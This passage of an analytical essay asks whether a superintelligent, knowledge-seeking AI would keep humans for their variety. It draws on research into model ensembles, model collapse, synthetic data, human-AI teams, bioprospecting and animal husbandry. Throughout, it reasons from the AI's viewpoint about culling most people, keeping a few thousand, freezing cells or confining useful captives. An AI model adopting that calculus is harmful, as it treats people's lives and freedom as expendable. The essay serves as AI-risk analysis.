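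The result was the same with specialist models. Li and colleagues took three models, one best at general knowledge, one at mathematics and one at reasoning about code, and tried 13 mixtures of them. On every subject, six answers from that subject's specialist beat every mixture, although the margin on general knowledge was only 0.1 points.

Variety did help when the other models were about as good. After combining 30 answers from one model, Li and colleagues added answers from a different model of nearly equal ability, and accuracy rose by about 2%. Adding a model that was 5% worse lowered it by more than 1.5%. They also measured the average quality and the diversity of the answers in more than 70 mixtures on each subject, and fitted the equation

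performance = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

after putting quality and diversity on a common scale. Both coefficients were positive on every subject, but α was between 1.4 and 3.2 times as large as β. In other words, more diversity improved the result if quality stayed the same, but a typical difference in quality mattered more than a typical difference in diversity. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the exact figures may be different for newer ones.

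Mixtures can also help when nobody knows which model suits the question. Li and colleagues pooled the three subjects and compared mixtures of models with six answers from the model that did best overall. Two mixtures scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. But a system that knew the subject and asked the right specialist scored 2.7 points more than the best mixture. An AI that could recognise what kind of problem it had would therefore lose much of this reason for mixing models.

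Whether a weaker model helps also depends on which questions it gets right. Suppose model A always answers the same 80% of questions correctly. Asking it a hundred times doesn't help with the other 20%. Model B answers only 60% correctly, but that includes half of the questions A gets wrong. Of every 100 questions, both models are right on 50, only A on 30, only B on 10, and neither on 10.

If a test can reliably identify correct answers, the pair gets 90 questions right. If nobody can tell which answer is correct and the system picks at random whenever the models disagree, the pair gets 70 right, fewer than the 80 A gets alone. If B also got wrong every question that A gets wrong, the pair could not get more than 80 right, even with a perfect test.

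Variety seems so useful in AlphaEvolve, and less so in mixtures of language models, partly because AlphaEvolve tests programs and throws out the bad ones. A strange suggestion can do little harm there beyond wasting some computing time. A model that combines answers without testing them may use a wrong one in its response. The same would be true if the suggestions came from people.

### How alike the models are

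If AI models all made the same mistakes, an AI would have more reason to look for ideas elsewhere. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They took 100 real requests, collected 50 answers to each from every model, and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with nearly the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1.

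In 79% of cases, the 50 answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. Two models from the same company gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Models from different companies used the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of different models may offer less variety than it seems to, because their developers train them in similar ways.

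They also tried min-p sampling, a method of choosing words that is meant to produce more varied text. It produced fewer near-copies, but 61% of the similarity scores were still above 0.8.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this. Jiang and colleagues reported that the metaphors about time formed two clusters, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues examined the metaphors in several ways, including by labelling what each one compared time to, and found that they did not fall into two groups.

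Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is about what counts as similar. A similarity of 0.8 looks very high beside the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for random pairs of answers, partly because most random pairs answer different requests. Any two descriptions of a phone case will resemble each other more than either resembles a motto. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent uniformity comes from answering the same request, though some remains after allowing for this. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched comparison.

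The number of kinds that Leinster and Cobbold's diversity index gives depends heavily on the similarity scale. Fifty answers with an average similarity of 0.8 count as only 1.24 kinds, but even fifty answers with a similarity of 0.15, typical of unrelated requests, would count as only about six.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied by the study's own kind of measure. Jiang and colleagues agree that such methods are part of the solution, but they want developers to train models to give varied answers by default, so that users don't have to ask. The need to ask would hardly matter to an AI that wanted variety, because if a better prompt gives it more varied ideas, it can write that prompt itself.

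Neither side claims to have shown that people would provide the variety the models lack. To find out, researchers could ask 50 people the same questions and measure how similar their answers were. This would measure differences in meaning, though, which are not the same as differences in mistakes. If a hundred models all answer an arithmetic question correctly, their lack of variety is not a problem. An AI seeking knowledge would care more about whether people could answer questions that its models got wrong.

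Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of a large set of answers, then compared their ratings with those of automatic judges. The judges' ratings matched people's less closely on answers that people disagreed about. An AI that used such judges to decide whose contributions were worth keeping might undervalue unusual contributions, even if those were the main reason to keep a varied population.

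### What people still contribute

People still contribute to these systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user of AlphaEvolve typically provides the function that scores its programs. Novikov and colleagues say the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems AlphaEvolve made discoveries on. For some matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve also did better when the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program.

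Only some of these contributions would matter to an AI with its own final goal. Much of what people give AlphaEvolve is its goal, which consists of a problem and a way to score answers. A knowledge-maximiser already has a goal, so it would need only people's ideas about how to reach it. The ideas that improved the matrix results are an example of such help, but they came from a small group of experts.

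Researchers are also automating some of the remaining human work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people designed the procedure that proposes improvements specifically for coding, so it is of limited use for anything else. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a later version that can also rewrite this procedure and still keeps an archive of earlier agents to build on.

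## Whether human variety can be replaced

Even an AI that needed no help with its research might need people to learn from. Language models learned most of what they know from human writing, and in some experiments, models got worse when they learned from one another's writing instead. An AI that could not avoid this problem would have a reason to keep people alive and writing.

### Training on the output of earlier models

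*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes *model collapse*, which happens when developers train one model on human text, train a second on the first one's output, and so on. The later models first lose the rare cases in the human text. Eventually their output has little variety and little resemblance to that text.

A small example shows why. Suppose that out of 100 short stories, ten are about teachers and one is about a lighthouse keeper. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new stories, choosing each subject at random. The chance that none of them is about a lighthouse keeper is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model, trained only on these new stories, cannot bring the subject back. The chance of losing the teachers in the same round is only about 1 in 38,000.

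Over ten rounds, the chance of losing the lighthouse keeper rises to about 84%, while for the teachers it is at most 18%. These figures come from a formula in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* by Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), who found that the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. By the same formula, a word that occurred 1,000 times in a much larger collection would have about an even chance of lasting nearly 3,000 rounds.

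Real models also make mistakes of their own. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole set, trained the next model on the replacement, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, but the fifth generation wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages. The damage was minor when each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles.

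Developers can keep their original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained several series of language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got steadily worse. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added each model's output to them, the later models did as well as the first or better. OpenAI's models had written the original stories, so the benefit came from keeping the first set of data and didn't depend on humans having written it.

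They also proved a version of this result for a simple statistical model. If each round replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error as the first, so ten rounds produce ten times the error. If the data accumulate, the latest errors are diluted in a larger and larger collection, and round i adds only 1/i² as much. After ten rounds, the limit on the error is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

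times the error of the first round. Even infinitely many rounds would bring it only to π²/6, or about 1.64.

Accumulation worked less well for pictures of faces. The generated faces still included men and women, but glasses and accessories disappeared. An AI that noticed this could go back to the original photographs, which were still in the collection.

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They argue that the catastrophic versions depend on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete their old data, though they expect models to lose some rare material. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, are more pessimistic, warning that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that a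 collapsed model can hardly ever recover. But they also list keeping real data as one remedy, and a developer who has the original data can always train a new model.

Model collapse therefore gives an AI a strong reason to keep the archive of human writing, but much less reason to keep the people who wrote it. Schaeffer and Kazdan's team point out that the leading companies have already collected this archive. The AI would also want fresh data from outside itself, but a telescope or a laboratory could supply that.

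### How far synthetic data has come

Developers now use huge amounts of synthetic data. For Trinity Large, a language model trained on 17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* by Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026). Most of these came from good web pages that the company selected and had models rewrite, for instance as questions and answers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model trained on a mixture of natural text, altered text and tasks generated from scratch.

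*It's All Training* (2026) tests how much a model can learn from a small amount of human writing. It turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning, then trained small models on that text alone. The models trained on far less text than a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and scored 4.7 points lower on multiple-choice questions and 0.7 points lower on open-ended ones. They did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, because the articles did not cover it.

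Agents can also learn in fictional worlds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. Its developers used the model to simulate 1,000 fictional worlds, with search results and web pages, and trained an agent to look things up in them. In one such world, 430 people might have moved to Mars by 2030. On a test that required searching the real web, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 after training with a live search engine.

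The fictional worlds had two advantages. The agent could not answer from memory, and the simulator deliberately gave it incomplete answers so that it had to keep searching. In a separate experiment with software tools, simulation without that kind of control gave no meaningful gain. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) adds that simulated training environments are often tidier than the real ones where agents later work.

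The simulator learned from more than 10 million records of interactions with real systems. It imitated web search worst, scoring 38 out of 100, compared with 68 for software engineering. Other models also scored lowest on search, which the developers attributed to the constantly changing web. An agent can apparently learn how to search in an invented world, but it has to consult the real world to learn facts about it.

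These systems all depend on human writing, directly or through the models that generated their data, so none of them shows that an AI could have started without people. But an optimiser deciding whether to keep people would already have that writing, and an AI seems able to do a lot with an old stock of it.

### People and AI working together

People might be worth more as partners than as a source of data. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences in standard deviations, which puts results from different tests on the same scale.

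On average, combinations of people and AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second comparison matters more to an AI that can choose not to involve people, and its results varied widely.

| Type of result | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
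| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| People were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and may be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and choices is probably real. The last two rows have firmer support. In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

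Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, people made the final decision. An optimiser could make that decision itself and accept only the human advice it expected to help. The losses in these experiments show that people misused the AI's advice, but those people may still have known things the AI could have used.

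The pooled results bear on two examples that Yudkowsky and Soares use in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* to argue that people would only get in the way. One is their claim that doctors who combine their knowledge with AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI alone. The results make that plausible when the AI is the better diagnostician, but not when the doctor is. Even when the AI is better, it might be more accurate still if it asked for the doctor's opinion and made the final decision itself.

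Their other example is chess, where they say that a person and a program together now play worse than the program alone. People could still help in 2005, when two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have become much stronger since then. This history supports Yudkowsky and Soares because it shows that a useful partnership can end as the machine improves. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and people may remain useful for much longer in fields where nobody can easily check who is right.

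The pooled experiments also used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Today's systems outperform people at more tasks, so more tasks probably belong in the last row of the table. Dividing the work better might offset some of this. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

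### Imitating people

An AI that wanted a human point of view could ask a model to imitate one. Researchers already use language models in place of survey respondents, and developers use them to simulate users. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), for example, describes a training system in which a language model invents the tasks and simulates both the users and the tools. A common complaint is that simulated respondents give less varied answers than real people do.

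One reason is that predicting each person and reproducing the whole population are different aims. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a question and 40% no, and a model has no other information about them. If it predicts the most likely answer for each person, it predicts yes every time, which is right for 60% of them but removes all the disagreement. If it instead predicts yes at random 60% of the time, it reproduces the overall split but is right for only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of people. So a model trained to predict individuals may make a population look more uniform than it is, while one that gets the overall percentages right may predict individuals poorly.

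Knowing more about each person would help with both aims, but rare kinds of people would still be hard to imitate. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated training on model output reduced the representation of minority groups most. A model trained on very little text by speakers of a small language would probably imitate them badly too.

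*It's All Training* describes a similar problem with generating questions. One large model produced a narrow range of phrasings and formats, even when its instructions changed. The solution was to randomly choose each question's type, difficulty, language and style, and the kind of person asking it, and then have a specially trained model write a question to fit. Like the grid in MAP-Elites, this method covers only the differences its designer thought to include. Real people have an advantage because they keep differing in ways that nobody has listed.

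An AI would also need real people to check its imitations against, but not very many. For a yes-or-no question, a random sample of about 9,600 people is enough to estimate the percentage who would say yes to within one percentage point, 95% of the time, however large the population is. An AI that kept only those 9,600 people could go on asking them questions, but it could not learn from them how a world economy or a city of ten million people behaves. It would need a large population only if it wanted to study things of that size and could not simulate them.

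### Processes that cannot be predicted without running them

Some facts about people may be impossible to predict, however good the AI's data are. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has argued that for many processes, the only way to find out what happens is to go through every step. He calls this *computational irreducibility*.

One of his examples is a row of black and white cells. At each step, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. If the row starts with a single black cell, the middle of the pattern soon looks random. Nobody has found a much quicker way to learn the middle cell's colour after a billion steps than working through them.

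If human history is like this, an AI that wants to know what people will do over the next century may have to let them live through it, which seems to give it a reason to keep people. But the AI may be able to run every step on a computer instead. A computer can work out the row of cells far faster than a person with a pencil and get the same answer. If the AI could run a whole society at a thousand times normal speed, a century would take about five weeks. Nobody can yet copy a human brain accurately enough to do this, so the AI would have this reason to keep real people only until it learned how.

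However, a copied society might not do what the original would have done. Suppose small differences double every day. If the copy starts out accurate to one part in a billion, it will be completely wrong after about 30 days, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Making it a thousand times more accurate would add only about ten days. An AI that wanted to know what the actual people on Earth would do might therefore have to keep them and watch. This is a better argument for keeping real people than irreducibility alone, since even very good copies would not be enough.

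It is much less clear why an AI would want to know what people will actually do. If it wants to predict people so that it can plan around them, it could get rid of them instead. If it wants to learn how civilisations develop, perhaps to prepare for meeting aliens, it may learn more from a thousand different simulated histories than from the one that really happens.

An AI might instead want as many facts as possible about the real world, including facts it could not have predicted. Human behavior would then add to its score, but so would the paths of storms on Jupiter, which are also hard to predict and don't require food or farmland. People would probably reveal more new patterns than storms, but so might systems that the AI built. Unpredictability alone can't make people irreplaceable, because it is easy to produce.

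People would be irreplaceable to an AI whose measure gave special weight to facts about humans. But copies might satisfy it if it cared about what humans are like in general rather than about the particular people now alive. Philosophers disagree about whether a person whose brain was copied into a computer would survive in the way that matters. If so, some of humanity could survive as part of the AI's research, but the AI could pause or delete them once it had learned enough.

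## How far usefulness has protected other species

Humans are the one real case of a dominant agent deciding which other species to keep. They have wiped out some species, farmed others and set aside reserves for a few, often based on how useful those species could be to them. An AI might act differently, but the human record shows how many members of a useful species people keep and how they treat them.

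### What the last species is worth

Conservationists have long argued that people should save wild species because one of them may contain an important new medicine. According to Resources for the Future's *Biodiversity Prospecting* (1997), nearly a quarter of prescription medicines in the United States contain active ingredients from plants, and doctors treat leukaemia with drugs derived from the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar. The argument that an AI should keep humanity varied for the discoveries people might make has the same form.

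Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, asked how much a drug company should pay to keep one more species in existence. In their model, the company tests species one at a time and stops when it finds the drug it wants, because a second source of the same drug is worth nothing extra. Both coffee and tea contain caffeine, for example, so a company that had found it in coffee would not need tea. An extra species therefore matters only if all the others fail, and its value is

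(pR − c)(1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the chance that a species contains the drug, R is the profit from the drug, c is the cost of a test and N is the number of other species. The first bracket is what the company expects to gain by testing the extra species. The rest is the chance that it will have to.

Simpson and colleagues assumed 250,000 plant species, a chance of about 1 in 83,000 that a test succeeds, a profit of $450 million from a success and a cost of $3,600 per test. The expected gain from testing the last species is then $1,800. There is a 5% chance that the company will need to test that species, so it is worth about $90 per search. If there are about ten searches a year indefinitely and future profits are discounted at 10% a year, the species is worth about $9,400 in total.

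This is an upper bound, because they chose the value of p that makes the result largest. If p were ten times higher, the company would almost certainly find the drug before it reached the last species, so that species would be worth less than a millionth of a dollar. If p were a third lower, the tests would only break even and the last species would be worth nothing. Losing a hectare of forest also eliminates only a small fraction of a species on average. Even in western Ecuador, the richest of the 18 regions they considered, a hectare was worth only about $21.

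On the same figures, all 250,000 species together are worth about $15 billion, or $60,000 each on average. *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation* (Simpson and Sedjo, 1996) compares this with the old paradox that water is essential to life but much cheaper than diamonds. Water is cheap because it is so plentiful that an additional amount has little value.

The formula also limits how much value one more person can add. Suppose each of eight billion people has the same independent chance of making a particular discovery. Whatever that chance is, and even if consulting people uses no resources, the last person adds less than one 20-billionth of the discovery's value. An AI that wanted many discoveries would add up this value across all of them. People's contributions are also not independent if Chakrabarti is right that most people sustain the civilisation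 that a few innovators depend on. But even an AI that found humanity as a whole very useful could have little use for most of its members.

A drug company also ignores some benefits that society would count. *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research* (Simpson and Craft, 1996) therefore included the benefits to patients and allowed for drugs that are only partial substitutes for one another. It still found that even a catastrophic loss of biodiversity would cost drug research a negligible amount compared with the value of world production, although the benefits might justify preserving some land with few other uses.

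### Knowing where to look

Rausser and Small (2000) argue in *Valuing Research Leads* that researchers use biology and traditional medicine to find the most promising plant species, rather than testing plants at random. They also argue that a company would pay a lot for access to those species.

Suppose ordinary plants are in unlimited supply, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the drug, and a test costs $100. Finding the drug takes 1,000 tests on average, or $100,000. Now suppose healers already use a certain fern, which raises its chance to 1 in 10. Testing the fern first costs $100 and gives a 10% chance of saving the $100,000, so access to it is worth $9,900. The drug's value doesn't affect this figure, provided the search is worth starting. If a test cost $1, the fern would be worth only $99. An AI that could test ideas using very few resources would similarly have less reason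 to keep even its most promising human advisers.

Rausser and Small estimated that a hectare in western Ecuador was worth $9,177 for drug research, over 400 times the earlier figure. But they agreed that companies had almost no reason to conserve species that showed no special promise.

Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, found that most of the gap came from different assumptions and very little from knowing where to look. When they repeated Rausser and Small's calculation with the land tested in random order, the value fell only to $8,836. Even testing the least promising land first gave $8,455.

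| Change from the earlier study | Multiplies the value by |
|---|---|
| Count only the 39,605 species in the 18 regions | 12.5 |
| Assume that each region loses species in proportion to lost land | 4 |
| Assume more searches a year | 2.5 |
| Assume cheaper tests | 2.5 |
| A slip in the discounting | 1.1 |
| Let regions differ in promise | 1.2 |
| Test the most promising land first | 1.04 |

The largest change came from leaving out most of the substitutes. A plant in Ecuador looks much more valuable if one ignores the 210,000 species outside the 18 regions. Similarly, anyone who counts only humans as a source of new ideas will overestimate how much an AI needs humans.

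When Costello and Ward took their inputs from published research and from laboratories, their average estimate for the richest region was $1.23 per hectare, and the most favourable combination of inputs gave $300. Allowing researchers to test the most promising species first raised the average to $14, which Costello and Ward still considered too little to pay for conservation on a large scale. Companies seem to agree. Merck's agreement with Costa Rica's biodiversity institute involved less than $5 million, and according to *The Price of Biodiversity* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, most of Merck's payments covered the processing of samples.

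The value rises steeply once most substitutes are gone. If extinctions left only 62,500 plant species, Costello and Ward's average would rise to $700 per hectare. An AI that kept people as possible sources of discoveries might therefore have good reason to spare the last few thousand people but almost no reason to spare the billions of others.

### How few are enough

Conservation biologists have worked out how many animals they need to preserve a species' genetic variety. They often measure variety by the chance that two copies of a gene, picked at random from the population, are different. Suppose they choose N animals at random to found a new population. Each animal carries two copies of each gene, so the sample contains 2N copies. If they now pick a copy from the sample, put it back and pick again, there is a 1/(2N) chance that they pick the same copy twice, in which case there is no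 difference. Otherwise they have two random copies from the original population, which differ as often as before. The sample therefore keeps a share of the original variety equal to

1 − 1/(2N)

Five animals keep 90% of a population's genetic variety, and fifty keep 99%. The same proportion is lost again in each generation, so a randomly breeding population that stays at fifty has about 82% left after twenty generations. Real populations usually lose variety faster, because some animals have many more offspring than others.

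This measure, like a similar index that ecologists use for species, barely changes when rare variants are lost. If one gene copy in a thousand carries a variant, a random sample of fifty people has about a 90% chance of missing it. A sample would need about 1,500 people to have a 95% chance of including it, or about 1.5 million if only one copy in a million carried it. The rule also doesn't account for culture. Humans speak roughly 7,000 languages, and fifty people could keep only a few of them in use.

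Many zoo breeding programmes accept some loss, aiming to keep 90% of a species' genetic variety for a hundred years. If a human generation is 25 years, 24 randomly chosen people would meet that target by the formula, provided that 24 children replaced their parents in each of four generations. A real programme would need more people, but far fewer than eight billion.

Storage takes even less space. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic, holds more than 1.3 million frozen samples of crop seeds as backups for other seed banks. In 2015 a research centre that had lost access to its collection in Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew some of its backups from the vault to grow replacements. San Diego's Frozen Zoo keeps living cells from more than 11,000 animals.

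Frozen cells can also return lost variety to a living population. All the black-footed ferrets in the American breeding programme descended from seven animals until scientists cloned an eighth from cells frozen in 1988. The first clone was born in 2020, and in 2024 a second clone from the same cells gave birth. Cloning still needs a living mother, and it restores an animal's genes but not what the animal had learned. An AI that wanted only human genes, however, might need only frozen cells and a few surrogate mothers.

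### Large numbers without variety

People keep enormous numbers of animals for food. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any one time, far more than any wild bird. But because farmers keep them for meat and eggs, chickens have become less varied as their numbers have grown. In 2008 the geneticist William Muir and colleagues estimated that commercial breeding lines lacked at least half of the genetic diversity of ancestral chickens. American dairies keep about nine million cows, mostly Holsteins, yet Holsteins lose genetic variety about as fast as a randomly breeding herd of fewer than 100 would.

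In 2019 the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization counted about 7,700 surviving local livestock breeds, meaning breeds found in only one country. It classed 26% of them as at risk of extinction and knew too little about another 67% to classify them. These breeds might one day supply resistance to a new disease, but a farmer who keeps a less productive breed loses money now, and most of any later benefit goes to other people. An AI in sole control would count the benefit to the whole system, so it might preserve them better than farmers have, though it could do so with only small herds and frozen embryos.

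Wild plants can suffer in the same way when they become profitable. Issues in Science and Technology describes the tagua palm, whose hard white nuts people carve into buttons and jewellery. Conservationists promoted the nuts to give local people a reason to keep the forest. But gatherers weed out other species that have no use, and the palm stands come to look more like farms than forests. An AI that found one human talent especially useful might similarly prefer many people with that talent to a mixed population.

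Laboratories deliberately remove variety from strains of mice by mating brothers with sisters. After twenty generations, the mice in a strain are almost genetically identical, so researchers can give a drug to half of them and be fairly confident that any difference between the groups comes from the drug. An AI that wanted to experiment on people would have the same reason to make them alike.

### How useful animals live

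Farmers protect their animals from hunger, cold, foxes and disease, because a dead hen lays no eggs. But they profit from the output of the whole shed, which may be highest when each hen is worse off. Suppose a shed holds 100 hens that each lay 300 eggs a year, for a total of 30,000. If the farmer crowds in 150 hens and each lays only 250, the total rises to 37,500. A farmer who cared only about profit would crowd them whenever the extra eggs were worth more than the extra feed.

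Chickens are safe as a species, but their usefulness protects very few of them for long. Farms usually slaughter meat chickens at about six or seven weeks, although a chicken can live for years. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks from egg-laying breeds soon after they hatch, because the males lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Breeding also changes the animals. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk, and that even farmers who are fond of their cattle do not let them choose their mates.

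Laboratory animals often have clean cages, good food and veterinary care, partly because sick or frightened animals spoil experiments. But researchers also give some of them cancer, again to get good data.

The stronger protections have mostly come from people who cared about the animals. The European Union banned the barest cages for hens from 2012, although they produced cheap eggs. The United States passed its first federal law on laboratory animals in 1966, after press reports about dealers who stole pet dogs and sold them for research. The law now excludes rats and mice bred for research, which make up most of the mammals in American laboratories but attract much less sympathy than dogs.

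Musk cites the reserves people have made for chimpanzees, but people also kept chimpanzees in laboratories because they were useful. By 2015 the US National Institutes of Health had little scientific need for them and decided to retire those it still held. A law passed in 2000 had already created a sanctuary for such animals and forbidden killing them merely because nobody needed them. Concern for the chimpanzees therefore kept them alive after they stopped being useful.

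Usefulness has sometimes protected animals in the wild. Zimbabwe's CAMPFIRE programme gives villagers the right to manage elephants and other animals on their land. Issues in Science and Technology reports that villagers would otherwise kill the animals to stop them trampling crops, but under the programme they can often earn more by selling hunting rights to foreigners. Hunters shoot a few of the elephants, and the rest roam freely because the hunters are paying for wild ones. For usefulness to protect people's freedom in the same way, an AI would have to gain more from free people than from captives.

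Concern for animals does not protect every kind equally either. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the same supplement, contrasts the popularity of pandas with the neglect of the gastric-brooding frog, which died out in the 1980s. The frog raised its young in its stomach, and researchers had hoped it would help them treat ulcers, but even this plausible use did not save it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people who preserved parasitic flies might prefer to alter them so they no longer caused their hosts agony. Similarly, an AI with its own preferences about nature might preserve humans but remove their music or their loneliness.

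### Where the comparison fails

Unlike hens, people can explain what they know, offer to help, and refuse to help if the AI mistreats them. An AI can't easily tell whether somebody is holding back a good idea, so it might have to reward people for sharing their ideas. That gives people some bargaining power while the AI needs those ideas, but it doesn't guarantee their freedom. In the late 1930s the Soviet secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and put him to work in a prison design office, where he led the design of the Tu-2 bomber. Prisoners in such offices ate better than those in ordinary labour camps.

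Human knowledge, unlike an egg, depends on schools, conversation and experience. A captive who had never lived in a society might have little to offer, so an AI that wanted original ideas could have reason to keep a whole community and give it some freedom. Sparing people might also take up a much smaller share of an AI's resources than forests and farmland take up of ours.

Other differences make the comparison too hopeful. Humans cannot yet do without other species, which supply their food and keep the soil, water and air healthy enough to live on. A self-sufficient AI would not depend on people in that way. It might also be better than humans at finding replacements. Drug companies extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle for about sixty years, but no longer needed the animals for it once they learned to make human insulin with genetically modified microbes.

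Humans are also social mammals who can feel for a caged chimpanzee because its distress resembles their own. Simpson and Sedjo say that biodiversity may be worth far more than drug companies would pay for it, and they mention ethical and aesthetic reasons to preserve it. Those reasons have saved species that nobody had a use for, but an AI might have no such reasons to save people.
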